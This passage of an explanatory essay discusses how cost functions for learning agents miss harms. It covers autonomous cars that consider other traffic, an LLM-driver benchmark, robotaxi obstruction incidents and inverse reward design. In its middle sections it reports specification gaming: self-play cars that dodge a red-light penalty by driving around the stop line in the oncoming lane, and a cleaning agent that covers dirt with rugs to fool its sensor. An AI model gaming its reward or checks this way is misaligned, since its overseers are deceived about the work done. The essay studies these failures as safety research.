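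At φ = 0 the ego considers only itself, at 45° it weighs itself and others equally, and at 90° it considers only others. Suppose that by slowing down, the ego would lose 1 point and the others would gain 3. The ego slows down if 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true for any angle above about 18°.

Toghi and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway with four automated cars, 20 human-driven ones, and another car trying to merge from a ramp. The ego vehicle's reward depends on distance, speed and smooth driving. The others' reward depends on how well nearby vehicles are doing, with more weight on closer ones, and includes a large bonus when the merging car gets onto the highway.

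Cars in this simulator can't stop on the highway or the ramp, so a car that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. An ego-only cost wouldn't register that crash, because the automated cars on the highway touch nothing. With a human-driven merging car, the results were:

| Automated cars on the highway | Successful merges | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Under half | Over half |
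| All consider only other automated cars | Under half | Over half |
| One considers everyone | 25.6% | 74.5% |
| All consider everyone | 87.8% | 12.8% |

In the successful cases, one automated car typically slowed down or changed lanes to open a gap, and the others sped up to make room. One considerate car wasn't enough, because the scenario required all four to cooperate.

The cars whose reward counted other automated cars but not human drivers learned to give weight to some vehicles besides themselves. This consideration didn't carry over well to human drivers, most of whom still didn't get onto the highway safely.

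The improvement in the last row occurred because the cars were rewarded for successful merges. It shows that the cars can learn to prevent a crash between other vehicles once a designer lists it, but it provides little evidence about what happens to harms that are still missing from the list.

The crash rates are also much higher than they would be on a real road. Real drivers can often stop at the end of a ramp, and Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions where merging was neither easy nor impossible. They also modeled the human drivers as fairly cautious. When they replaced the merging driver with an automated car that took more risks, it still failed in more than a third of episodes with selfish cars on the highway.

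Two companion papers used similar merging tasks. In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), the merging car traveled about 220 meters on average among selfish cars and about 450 meters among cars with φ = 45°. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) gave separate weights to the ego vehicle, other automated cars and human drivers, and found that too much altruism also made traffic flow worse. The main study likewise found the fewest crashes and failed merges at an angle between the two extremes.

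Valiente and colleagues extended the reward to include other vehicles' speeds and crashes, which covers the main omission in MetaDrive's cost. Considerate cars had the largest advantage over selfish cars when the human drivers were aggressive. But cars trained among cautious drivers did badly among aggressive drivers. Valiente and colleagues think the cars had learned to rely on people to yield.

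### The case for counting only the ego's collisions

An ego-only cost is easy to measure because a car can detect its own collisions. It may never detect a crash in the traffic behind it. Toghi and colleagues address this by having the automated cars share their observations by radio, which works only if enough cars on the road can do so.

Even with perfect information, it would be hard to determine which crashes a car caused. Abouelazm and colleagues note that it is already hard to assign the ego's own collisions to the right type of road user and level of severity. For crashes between others, a designer would also have to know what would have happened if the ego had driven differently. Rerunning the same traffic with a different ego policy is possible only in a simulator.

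One reply is that the agent may not need to attribute crashes exactly. Toghi and colleagues gave more weight to nearby vehicles, a crude form of attribution, and their cars still learned to help. If a crash would happen whatever the ego vehicle does, a fixed penalty for it lowers every policy's score equally, so it makes learning noisier but doesn't change which policy is best.

A budget is more sensitive to such crashes. Suppose other vehicles crash 0.3 times per episode regardless of what the ego does, and the designer sets a budget of 0.2 crashes. No policy can meet it, so the multiplier rises without limit, and the ego eventually gives up almost any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in crashes. The designer could instead limit the extra crashes, compared with the same traffic under a reference driver. That again requires reruns, so it is practical only in simulation.

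A second argument is that a beginner that incurs large penalties for every crash may learn that it is safest not to move, and then never learn to drive. Adding crashes between others makes this worse, since the ego has less control over them. Knox and colleagues answer, for the ego's own collisions, that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. The same schedule could work for crashes between others.

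Defenders of ego-only costs can also argue that it is unfair to penalize the ego vehicle when it obeys the rules and another driver reacts badly. Cars on a highway may have the right of way over a car on the ramp, so the selfish cars in the merging study may have broken no law.

But ego-only costs don't depend on fault either. MetaDrive's cost function doesn't check who caused a collision, and it assigns no cost when the ego vehicle's illegal lane change makes two other cars crash. Being able to prevent a crash is also different from being at fault for it. A highway driver who could easily make room for a merging car can prevent a crash whether or not the law requires it.

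Toghi and colleagues consider the related complaint that slowing a line of traffic for one merging car is unfair to everyone behind. In their simulations, both the human-driven and the automated cars traveled farther on average when the automated cars made room than when they were selfish.

Counting harm to other people also forces designers to compare unlike outcomes, such as a minute's delay for 20 drivers and a small risk of injury to one. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. The US Department of Transportation already values small risks of death this way, using $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A driving cost in these units would give the same weight to a death in the ego vehicle and a death two cars back.

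## Language-model drivers, robotaxis and the traffic around them

*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) reran simulated traffic with different ego drivers to measure how much cars driven by language models burden the vehicles around them. The evidence on robotaxis on public roads comes mostly from incident reports.

### The same scene with two drivers

VehicleArena is a 3D simulation of city driving. A language model receives a camera image and gives commands, such as setting a target speed, braking, changing lanes or turning at a junction. The car follows each command until the next one. A second language model plays the passenger, who might ask for music or a gentler ride. A traffic simulator called SUMO moves all the vehicles and uses its own rules to control the background traffic.

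The test has 112 tasks. In the 80 basic tasks, the ego vehicle is the only car driven by a language model, and it shares the road with about 13 others on average. In the 32 multi-agent tasks, it shares the road with three other cars driven by language models and about 10 driven by SUMO.

SUMO first drives the ego vehicle through each task. The model under test then drives it through the same task, with the same settings for every other vehicle. If the other vehicles do worse in the second run, the model's driving is the likely cause.

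The SUMO run also sets the deadline, which is normally 10 seconds after the last SUMO-driven vehicle arrives or the last scheduled event happens, whichever is later. The average time limit is 90 seconds in the basic tasks and 50 seconds in the multi-agent ones.

### Four measures of burden

Yang and colleagues compare the two runs vehicle by vehicle and plot four burdens on a chart:

| Burden on surrounding vehicles | What it measures | Amount that scores 100 on the chart |
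|---|---|---|
| Arrival delay | Extra time taken to arrive | 45 vehicle-seconds per task |
| Queueing delay | Extra time spent waiting in queues | 60 vehicle-seconds per task |
| Collisions | Rise in the share of vehicles that have at least one collision | 1.25 percentage points |
| Non-arrivals | Rise in the share of vehicles that miss the deadline | 100 percentage points |

If a vehicle arrives at time a_S when SUMO drives the ego and at time a_M when the model drives it, the vehicle adds max(0, a_M − a_S) to the arrival delay. Suppose the model delays one car by 20 seconds, lets another arrive 15 seconds earlier and keeps a third from arriving. The arrival delay is 20 vehicle-seconds. The second car's gain doesn't reduce it, and the third car counts only as a non-arrival because arrival delay covers only vehicles that arrive in both runs.

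Yang and colleagues rank the models by averaging the four chart scores, and they describe this average as a visual summary, not a metric. It weights collisions so heavily that one extra percentage point of collisions adds as much to it as 80 extra percentage points of non-arrivals. The multi-agent tasks contain about 426 surrounding vehicles in total, so one extra crash between two of them adds at least 37 points to the collision score.

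### No collisions and the largest burden

The ego vehicle's own results were:

| Model | Ego collisions | Mean speed (km/h) | Arrived, basic | Arrived, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 11.4 | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 16.8 | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 19.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 18.5 | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 19.0 | 62.5% | 56.3% |
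| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 18.6 | 51.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 16.9 | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18 | 14.8 | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 14.3 | 17.5% | 18.8% |

Yang and colleagues compared the average burden that seven models placed on surrounding traffic. GPT-5.6-Sol had the largest burden, although it never hit anything. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the smallest but collided four times. A cost function that counted only the ego vehicle's collisions would therefore have ranked GPT-5.6-Sol above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, despite its greater burden on other traffic.

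In the basic tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's burden came mainly from delays and missed trips, which fits its low speed. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest burden in the basic tasks but the largest in the multi-agent ones, where it also caused the biggest rise in collisions among surrounding vehicles.

In the multi-agent tasks, every model lowered the arrival rate of the surrounding vehicles compared with SUMO, but Qwen3.8-Max also lowered their collision rate. The chart shows this improvement as zero because it cannot display negative values.

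Avoiding collisions does help other traffic in one respect. A crash in VehicleArena disables the vehicles involved, and the wrecks stay on the road as obstacles. A driver that prevents a crash therefore also prevents the queue that would form behind it, much as the robot with two speeds avoided breaking vases by slowing down for hazards. But a car that drives very slowly to avoid a crash can also cause a queue.

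VehicleArena also gives each ego vehicle a driving score, which penalizes some kinds of obstruction. The car starts with 100 points and loses 10 when it blocks an intersection for three seconds, then 10 more for every further five seconds. A car that blocks one for 20 seconds therefore loses at least 40 points. Cars also lose points for stopping without good reason, but not for driving slowly. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest driving score of the nine models in the multi-agent tasks, at 87.2.

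### Why the delays are not evidence of displacement

Yang and colleagues gave general-purpose models driving tools and instructions but didn't train them under a collision cost, so the experiment can't show that limiting ego collisions caused the delays. GPT-5.6-Sol may have been slow for other reasons. It checked the road often but did little each time, which Yang and colleagues describe as unproductive planning. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also had no collisions, yet it drove almost 50% faster and arrived far more often, so avoiding collisions didn't require driving as slowly as GPT-5.6-Sol did.

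Researchers could adapt the experiment with the free vase to test for displacement here. They would tighten the limit on one model's own collisions and measure the burden on other vehicles.

The passenger requested some of the slow driving. In one foggy scene, the passenger asked the car to slow to about 10 km/h for the last 70 meters. When Yang and colleagues removed the passenger, Kimi-K3's arrival rate across all tasks rose from 48.2% to 59.8%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 50.0% to 63.4%. Kimi-K3 completed 21 tasks only without the passenger. In 9 of those tasks, the run with the passenger had timed out after Kimi-K3 followed a request to slow down. SUMO's driving rules don't respond to such requests, so the comparison with SUMO partly measures the effect of the passenger's requests.

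The deadlines also affect the results. The last SUMO-driven vehicle may have only 10 seconds to spare, and arriving 12 seconds late counts the same as never arriving.

Chance probably adds to the measured delays in the multi-agent tasks. The other language models choose their actions partly at random, so they might behave differently in a second run even with the same ego driver. This variation would raise the measured delay because one car's gain can't offset another's loss.

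Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a count of ego collisions doesn't measure harm to others. This conclusion depends only on the mismatch between collisions and burden, not on what caused the burden.

### Cars that are safe only for themselves

Robotaxis show the same mismatch on public roads. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a common complaint that a driverless car is "acting in a narrowly safe way by not crashing into things" while burdening other road users. Their examples include a car that stops in its lane because its software can't determine what to do, and one that brakes for no visible reason and risks a crash behind it.

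Koopman and Widen trace part of the problem to definitions. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines harm as injury to people and addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. If a robotaxi meets something it can't handle, stops as designed and blocks a fire engine, it has hit nobody and nothing has malfunctioned. A second standard, ISO 21448, also covers gaps in a system's requirements, but they think it is still based on the assumption that most losses will come from crashes.

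They propose a wider definition of loss that includes burdens on society, and they want designers to treat safety as a set of constraints instead of one total risk to minimize. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated driving halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If there were 100 deaths a year before, including 20 pedestrians, there would now be 50, including 40 pedestrians. A budget of 60 total deaths would allow this, but a separate budget of 20 pedestrian deaths would not.

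Koopman and Widen doubt that a design team could analyze every way a car might disrupt the traffic around it. They suggest rules of behavior instead. For example, a car could pull out of the way whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. It could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

Such rules are easier to apply than a measure of total disruption, because the car doesn't have to predict its effect on everyone else. But each rule covers one named situation, so the list can have gaps. Koopman and Widen partly allow for this by asking developers to keep looking for new losses after the cars are on the road.

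They wrote after the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. They acknowledge that no reported interference in the city was definitively shown to have hurt anyone, and that human drivers make the same kinds of mistakes.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Koopman and Widen also asked what robotaxis would do if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire knocked out signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

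The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

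According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

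Waymo's reply, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead signals. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation first, to ensure it makes the safest choice. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

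This case is a better candidate for displacement than anything in VehicleArena. Waymo added the confirmation step as a precaution, and that evening it delayed other people. It is unclear whether the step caused more harm than it prevented, because nobody knows how many of the waiting cars would have crashed if they had gone ahead.

The power cut also shows that a budget on average cost can miss the harm from many cars stopping at once. Spread over a year, 1,500 stops by Waymo's cars would be about four a day, and traffic could flow around most of them. If all 1,500 happened in one evening, the average cost per trip over the year would be the same, but each stopped car would make it harder to get around the others. A Stanford CIS commentary points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing them.

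At a hearing in March 2026, the city's fire and emergency departments recommended feeding their "avoid the area" alerts into Waymo's software. Waymo's representative couldn't commit to this at the meeting, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a video in which a police officer talks to the company through the car's speaker system, and the car leaves after at least a minute. The ambulance service said the delay did not significantly affect patient care. Its chief said other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin 6th Street shooting*).

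City officials later described a second obstruction that night. The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymo cars sat at an intersection on the route firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances began to queue behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes while the signal went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

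An Austin police lieutenant said that driverless cars had struggled to follow people directing traffic since July 2023, and that they followed traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one over manual traffic control and one over closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

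Waymo confirmed that the car in the video was its own, but it didn't attend the city's public meeting about the incident. It said it had already answered officials' questions in private briefings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company told the Chronicle that it had also given officials a confidential account of lessons learned and planned improvements.

### Crash rates and obstruction

Robotaxi companies usually defend their cars' safety by comparing them with human drivers. Koopman and Widen say that Waymo and Cruise mainly relied on the claim that automated driving lowers people's overall risk. That comparison matters because a large enough fall in serious crashes could outweigh many one-minute blockages. But crash rates don't count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

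Comparing obstruction by robotaxis and human drivers is harder. Austin's public dashboard lists 248 incidents involving driverless cars since 2023, but it mixes collisions with near misses, stalled cars and ignored police directions. City officials note that nobody has independently verified the reports. A fair comparison would need the number of emergency vehicles that robotaxis and human drivers each block per million miles on the same streets.

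None of these incidents shows which costs an operator used in training. Waymo (2026) describes a separate system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits, traffic laws and the risk of a collision, but this does not show what the training objective was. A car could block an ambulance because it failed to recognize the emergency, or because its request for help was in a queue, even if its training had penalized obstruction heavily.

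Regulators have begun to list obstruction as a hazard. In a July letter to developers, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. NHTSA thus applied an existing definition to the problem, although Koopman and Widen would prefer to rewrite the definitions.

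*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a rule that penalizes companies when the blockage lasts more than 30 minutes. The ambulance delay in San Francisco was longer than that, but the blockage in Austin lasted about a minute. If this were the only penalty for obstruction, an operator would pay nothing when its car blocked responders for 29 minutes.

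## A red-light penalty with a gap and a cleaning penalty without one

An operator could find the gap in California's 30-minute rule by reading it. A learning agent can find such a gap by trial and error, as some simulated cars did with a penalty for running red lights. By contrast, the penalties in a small cleaning simulation cover every way to make the room look clean without cleaning it.

### The stop line on the Tartu map

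Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies by *self-play*, in which one policy drives all the moving cars in a simulation and learns from all of them at once. They hope to use such a policy on real roads in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The reward includes these terms:

| Event | Effect on reward |
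|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the road's edge | A penalty with a weight from 0 to 1, higher at speed |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | A penalty from 0 to 1 |
| Facing against the direction of the lane | A penalty of up to 0.025 per step of 0.1 seconds |
| Crossing the line at a stop or yield sign | None |

The weights varied at random from car to car during training, and the policy received each car's weights as an input. The simulation therefore contained both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set all the weights to their maximum.

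The stop line at a traffic light crosses only the lanes that enter the intersection. A car can avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane and entering the intersection on red. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, and one of the two trained models used it.

Sisask and colleagues tested that model in CARLA, a driving simulator with standard test routes, and inspected 110 of its red-light violations. They estimate that in about 16% of them, or roughly 18, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

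In the other 84% of cases, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The training penalty applies only if the car is touching the line while the light is red, so these cars avoided it. CARLA still recorded a violation because it also counts cars that aren't yet fully inside the intersection when the light changes.

A rough calculation suggests why the bypass can be worth taking. At the maximum weights, the penalty for crossing the line on red is 1. Waypoints are about 5 seconds apart, so waiting through a 10-second red light, the longest in training, delays about 0.5 of reward. Each second in the oncoming lane adds a penalty of about 0.25, if the simulator measures the car's direction against that lane. The bypass can therefore be better for the car's reward than either waiting or crossing the line, as long as no car is coming the other way. The bypass penalty was even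 smaller for many of the cars in training, since half of them had less than a tenth of the maximum weight for facing the wrong way.

Without a red-light penalty, a car in a hurry would have no reason to leave its lane and would drive straight through the light. So in those 18 or so cases, the penalty failed to prevent the violation and probably added some driving on the wrong side of the road. It presumably also made many other cars wait, but those cars wouldn't appear in a sample of violations.

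Sisask and colleagues could test for displacement without retraining, because the weights are inputs to the policy. They could run the same model with the red-light weight at 0 and then at 1, and compare how often cars enter the oncoming lane at a red light.

### Why Gigaflow had few violations

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, the system whose results the Tartu study was trying to reproduce. Gigaflow also penalizes crossing a stop line at a red light, and Sisask and colleagues believe that it modeled traffic lights in much the same way as they did. Its results on the same three sets of routes were very different. The table gives violations per kilometer, the unit specified in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*:

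| Routes | Red lights, Tartu | Red lights, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu | Stop signs, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The mismatch over late lights can't explain the whole difference. If 16% of the Tartu model's violations on each set of routes were bypasses, the bypasses alone would amount to between 0.35 and 0.59 per kilometer.

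Gigaflow's stop lines may have crossed the whole road, leaving no gap. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't give the lines' width. If the lines did have the same gap, Gigaflow's results show that an agent can leave it almost unused.

The penalties for driving the wrong way may also matter. In the Tartu simulation, this penalty depends on time, so a car that drives quickly past the line gets a smaller penalty than one that drives slowly past it. Gigaflow adds a term that grows with speed, so part of its penalty depends on distance, and driving faster doesn't reduce that part.

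Gigaflow also had about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu model and trained on about 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57. More training might have taught its policy to wait, but it also gives an agent more chances to find a gap in the penalty.

The length of the red lights probably doesn't explain the difference. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept them to 10 seconds or less so that a car with a substantial penalty would never gain by running one, and the Tartu simulation had the same maximum.

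### Other ways to discourage running red lights

Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red, whichever lane the car used to get there. The penalty would need an exception for cars that crossed the line before the light changed, or it would penalize most of the late-light cases too.

Rewarding cars for stopping causes a different problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with an older reward function that rewarded a car for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, and some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward at the next red one. In many training runs, the policies stopped doing this later in training, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

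Jaeger and colleagues replaced that reward with one for progress along the route, which a car can't increase by waiting. If the car crashes or runs a red light, the episode ends and it receives no further reward. A violation therefore loses the car more reward, but only if the simulator detects it. With the Tartu stop lines, a car that ran the light in the oncoming lane would have gone undetected and kept its reward.

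A penalty that reduces a harm can seem to make a policy worse if the final score doesn't count that harm. In an experiment from *DriveZero* (2026), adding a red-light penalty cut a policy's violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%. Its scores on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six test settings. nuPlan doesn't score red-light violations, so these results reflect any progress the policy lost by stopping but not its improved compliance with red lights. The project's main results come from a policy that had no red-light penalty.

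### Yielding without a stop-sign penalty

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated all of them as yield signs and didn't penalize cars for crossing the line. Stop-sign violations in CARLA were therefore common, and they watched recordings of 117:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The car didn't stop, and had no other vehicle to yield to | 62% |
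| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Caution spread only partially. The reward penalizes collisions, and stopping for an approaching car helps avoid them. Stopping at an empty intersection avoids nothing the reward penalizes, so training gave the policy no incentive to do it.

In the 38% of violations where another vehicle mattered, the car yielded about 63% of the time. Its true rate was probably higher, because the sample excludes every case where it stopped correctly at the sign.

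A second test shows that the policy had learned to avoid crashes but not to obey the stop line. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept a constant speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

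Avoiding crashes in this way depends on the other driver cooperating. A person driving on the main road would expect the car at the stop line to wait, and might not brake when it pulled out. In CARLA, two of the model's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

The policy also yielded to pedestrians, though inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it stopped for 14% of them, drove behind 71% and cut in front of 15%. The listed penalties include collisions with vehicles and the road's edge but not with pedestrians, although the simulator may treat pedestrians as vehicles.

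Even if it doesn't, some caution could carry over because the policy receives each object's size, position and speed but not its type, so a pedestrian looks like a small, slow vehicle. The Safety Gym robots, by contrast, sense hazards and vases separately.

The collision penalty plausibly causes all this yielding, but Sisask and colleagues didn't test this directly. They found that cars with low collision weights crashed more often. Pairs in which both cars had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs on the road but 8% of collisions. Repeating the stop-line and crosswalk scenes with the collision weight near 0 would show how much of the yielding depends on the penalty.

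### A cleaning robot that can hide the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time. Vacuuming picks up a unit or, at the bin, drops off the one the robot is carrying.

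The robot is meant to deliver dirt to the bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The robot can raise this count by covering dirt, or by picking up a unit and never delivering it. The cost function adds 1 for every unit covered, and 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the episode ends after 40 steps.

Each unit of dirt ends up in one of four places:

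| Final place | Rise in sensor count | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the rise in the sensor count equals deliveries plus cost. Adding the rows for all four units gives the same equation for the whole episode, whatever the robot does:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost

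Going through the robot's actions confirms that the list is complete. Only vacuuming and covering affect the dirt. Dirt on the floor can go under a rug or into the robot, and dirt in the robot can go only into the bin. Dirt under a rug or in the bin stays there. Every way the robot can raise the sensor count is therefore either a delivery or a cost.

### What a hard cap guarantees

If the cost can never exceed K in any episode, the equation implies

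deliveries ≥ sensor gain − K

When K = 0, every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin. When K = 1, a sensor gain of 3 means at least two deliveries. The inequality holds only on average if an ordinary budget replaces K.

The cap makes the sensor trustworthy but doesn't guarantee a clean room, because a robot that stands still for 40 steps has a cost of 0 and delivers nothing.

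A hard cap is also harder to enforce than it may seem. The paper suggests ending the episode early or blocking actions after K costly events. Suppose K = 1 and the robot covers one unit while carrying another. Ending the episode then leaves the robot holding undelivered dirt, which brings the cost to 2. To keep the cost within the cap, the designer would also have to make sure the robot delivers whatever it picks up before time runs out.

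The paper didn't test a hard cap. Its constrained agent trained with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost.

### The results and their limits

The paper compares an agent that trained on the sensor reward alone with one that also had the cost penalty:

| | Sensor reward only | With cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest cleaning | None | 20 episodes |
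| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Reported sensor gain | 2 | 3 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |

Both agents ended with the same sensor count, although only one had delivered any dirt. Hand-written policies also got nearly the same counts across 20 random layouts. A policy that covered everything averaged a count of 24.0 with no deliveries, and one that actually cleaned averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries.

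The published figures for the first agent are inconsistent. Of the 25 cells, four start out dirty and one holds the bin, so the sensor count should start at 20. A final count of 23 would be a gain of 3, but the paper reports a gain of 2. If the agent covered two units and was still carrying a third, both its gain and its cost should be 3. If it only covered two, its final count should be 22. The equation holds in either case because it follows from the rules of the simulation, but these figures can't be used to check it.

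The constrained agent's figures do add up, since 3 = 2 + 1. But it covered nothing, so the cost of 1 means it was still carrying a unit of dirt at the end, although the paper describes its final policy as free of abandoned dirt. The fourth unit must have stayed on the floor.

The paper attributes the two undelivered units to inefficient navigation, but the training setup may also have contributed. The agent discounts future rewards by 5% per step. If it picks up dirt 20 steps before the end, it gains 1 immediately, while the later penalty of 2 counts for about 0.72. The agent's inputs also don't include a clock, so it can't tell when the episode is about to end.

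It is hard to know how much the penalty itself achieved, because only the constrained agent had demonstrations, which made up half of every batch of its training data. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory and its deliveries fell back toward those of the unconstrained agent, so the demonstrations were important for keeping up deliveries. Training an agent with demonstrations but no penalty would show what the penalty adds.

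Both agents also trained and ran on a single layout, so the results don't show whether the constrained agent would clean honestly if the dirt or the bin were somewhere else.

### Why only one of the lists is complete

The cleaning list is complete because dirt can end up in only four places, and the designer wrote the rules for how it gets there. A car can cross an intersection along countless slightly different paths, and the Tartu penalty applied only to paths that crossed a short line.

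Designers could close the gap without listing all those paths by extending the stop line across the whole road and penalizing any car that crosses it toward the intersection on red. Every way in would then cross either a stop line or the edge of the road, and crossing the edge is already penalized. Checking the map for openings is much easier than predicting every maneuver.

The cleaning cost also requires more knowledge than the sensor provides, so nobody could calculate it in a real room with only that sensor. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, and ignoring discounting and the extra rewards that guide exploration, the agent's total reward would be the sensor gain minus the cost, which by the equation equals the number of deliveries. The paper says the agent never receives the true reward in training, as would be the case where nobody can measure it. But anyone who can detect every covered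 or undelivered unit can already work out how many units reached the bin.

The cleaning list is also complete for only one kind of harm. It includes every way to fool the sensor about dirt, but it wouldn't stop a real robot from scratching the floor. A real vacuum might also put half the dirt in its bag and blow the rest around the room, which fits none of the four rows. The paper acknowledges that its equation may fail when one action both helps and harms the true goal.

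It also compares the simulation to AI tools that design biological sequences and receive a score from a toxicity classifier, but it includes no experiments on them. To write a complete cost function for such a tool, a designer would have to know every way a harmful sequence could pass the classifier.

Failing to yield at a stop line is difficult to put on a list for a more basic reason. Sisask and colleagues say they can't yet write a penalty for it because they haven't found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded. They suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers for such behavior.

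## Inverse reward design: avoiding lava the designer left out

A designer could have found the gap in the Tartu stop lines by checking the map, but no such check helps with an object that isn't in the training environment. Inverse reward design is a method for that case. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and relies on that evidence only for the kinds of environment the designer had in mind.

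### A reward written for dirt and grass

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduce the method with the example of Alice, an engineer building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. The robot behaves well on her test maps, but after deployment it comes to a patch of lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

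A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on Alice's maps, because they contained no lava. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence that she considers lava safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot similarly works out which goals would have led a designer to write this reward for these maps.

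### From the written reward to the true one

A feature is something the robot can count along a route, such as grass cells. The reward for a route is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by a weight. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights that would express what the designer wants, and φ(v) the average feature counts when the robot follows v in the training environment. The robot's average reward under w is then w·φ(v).

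The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

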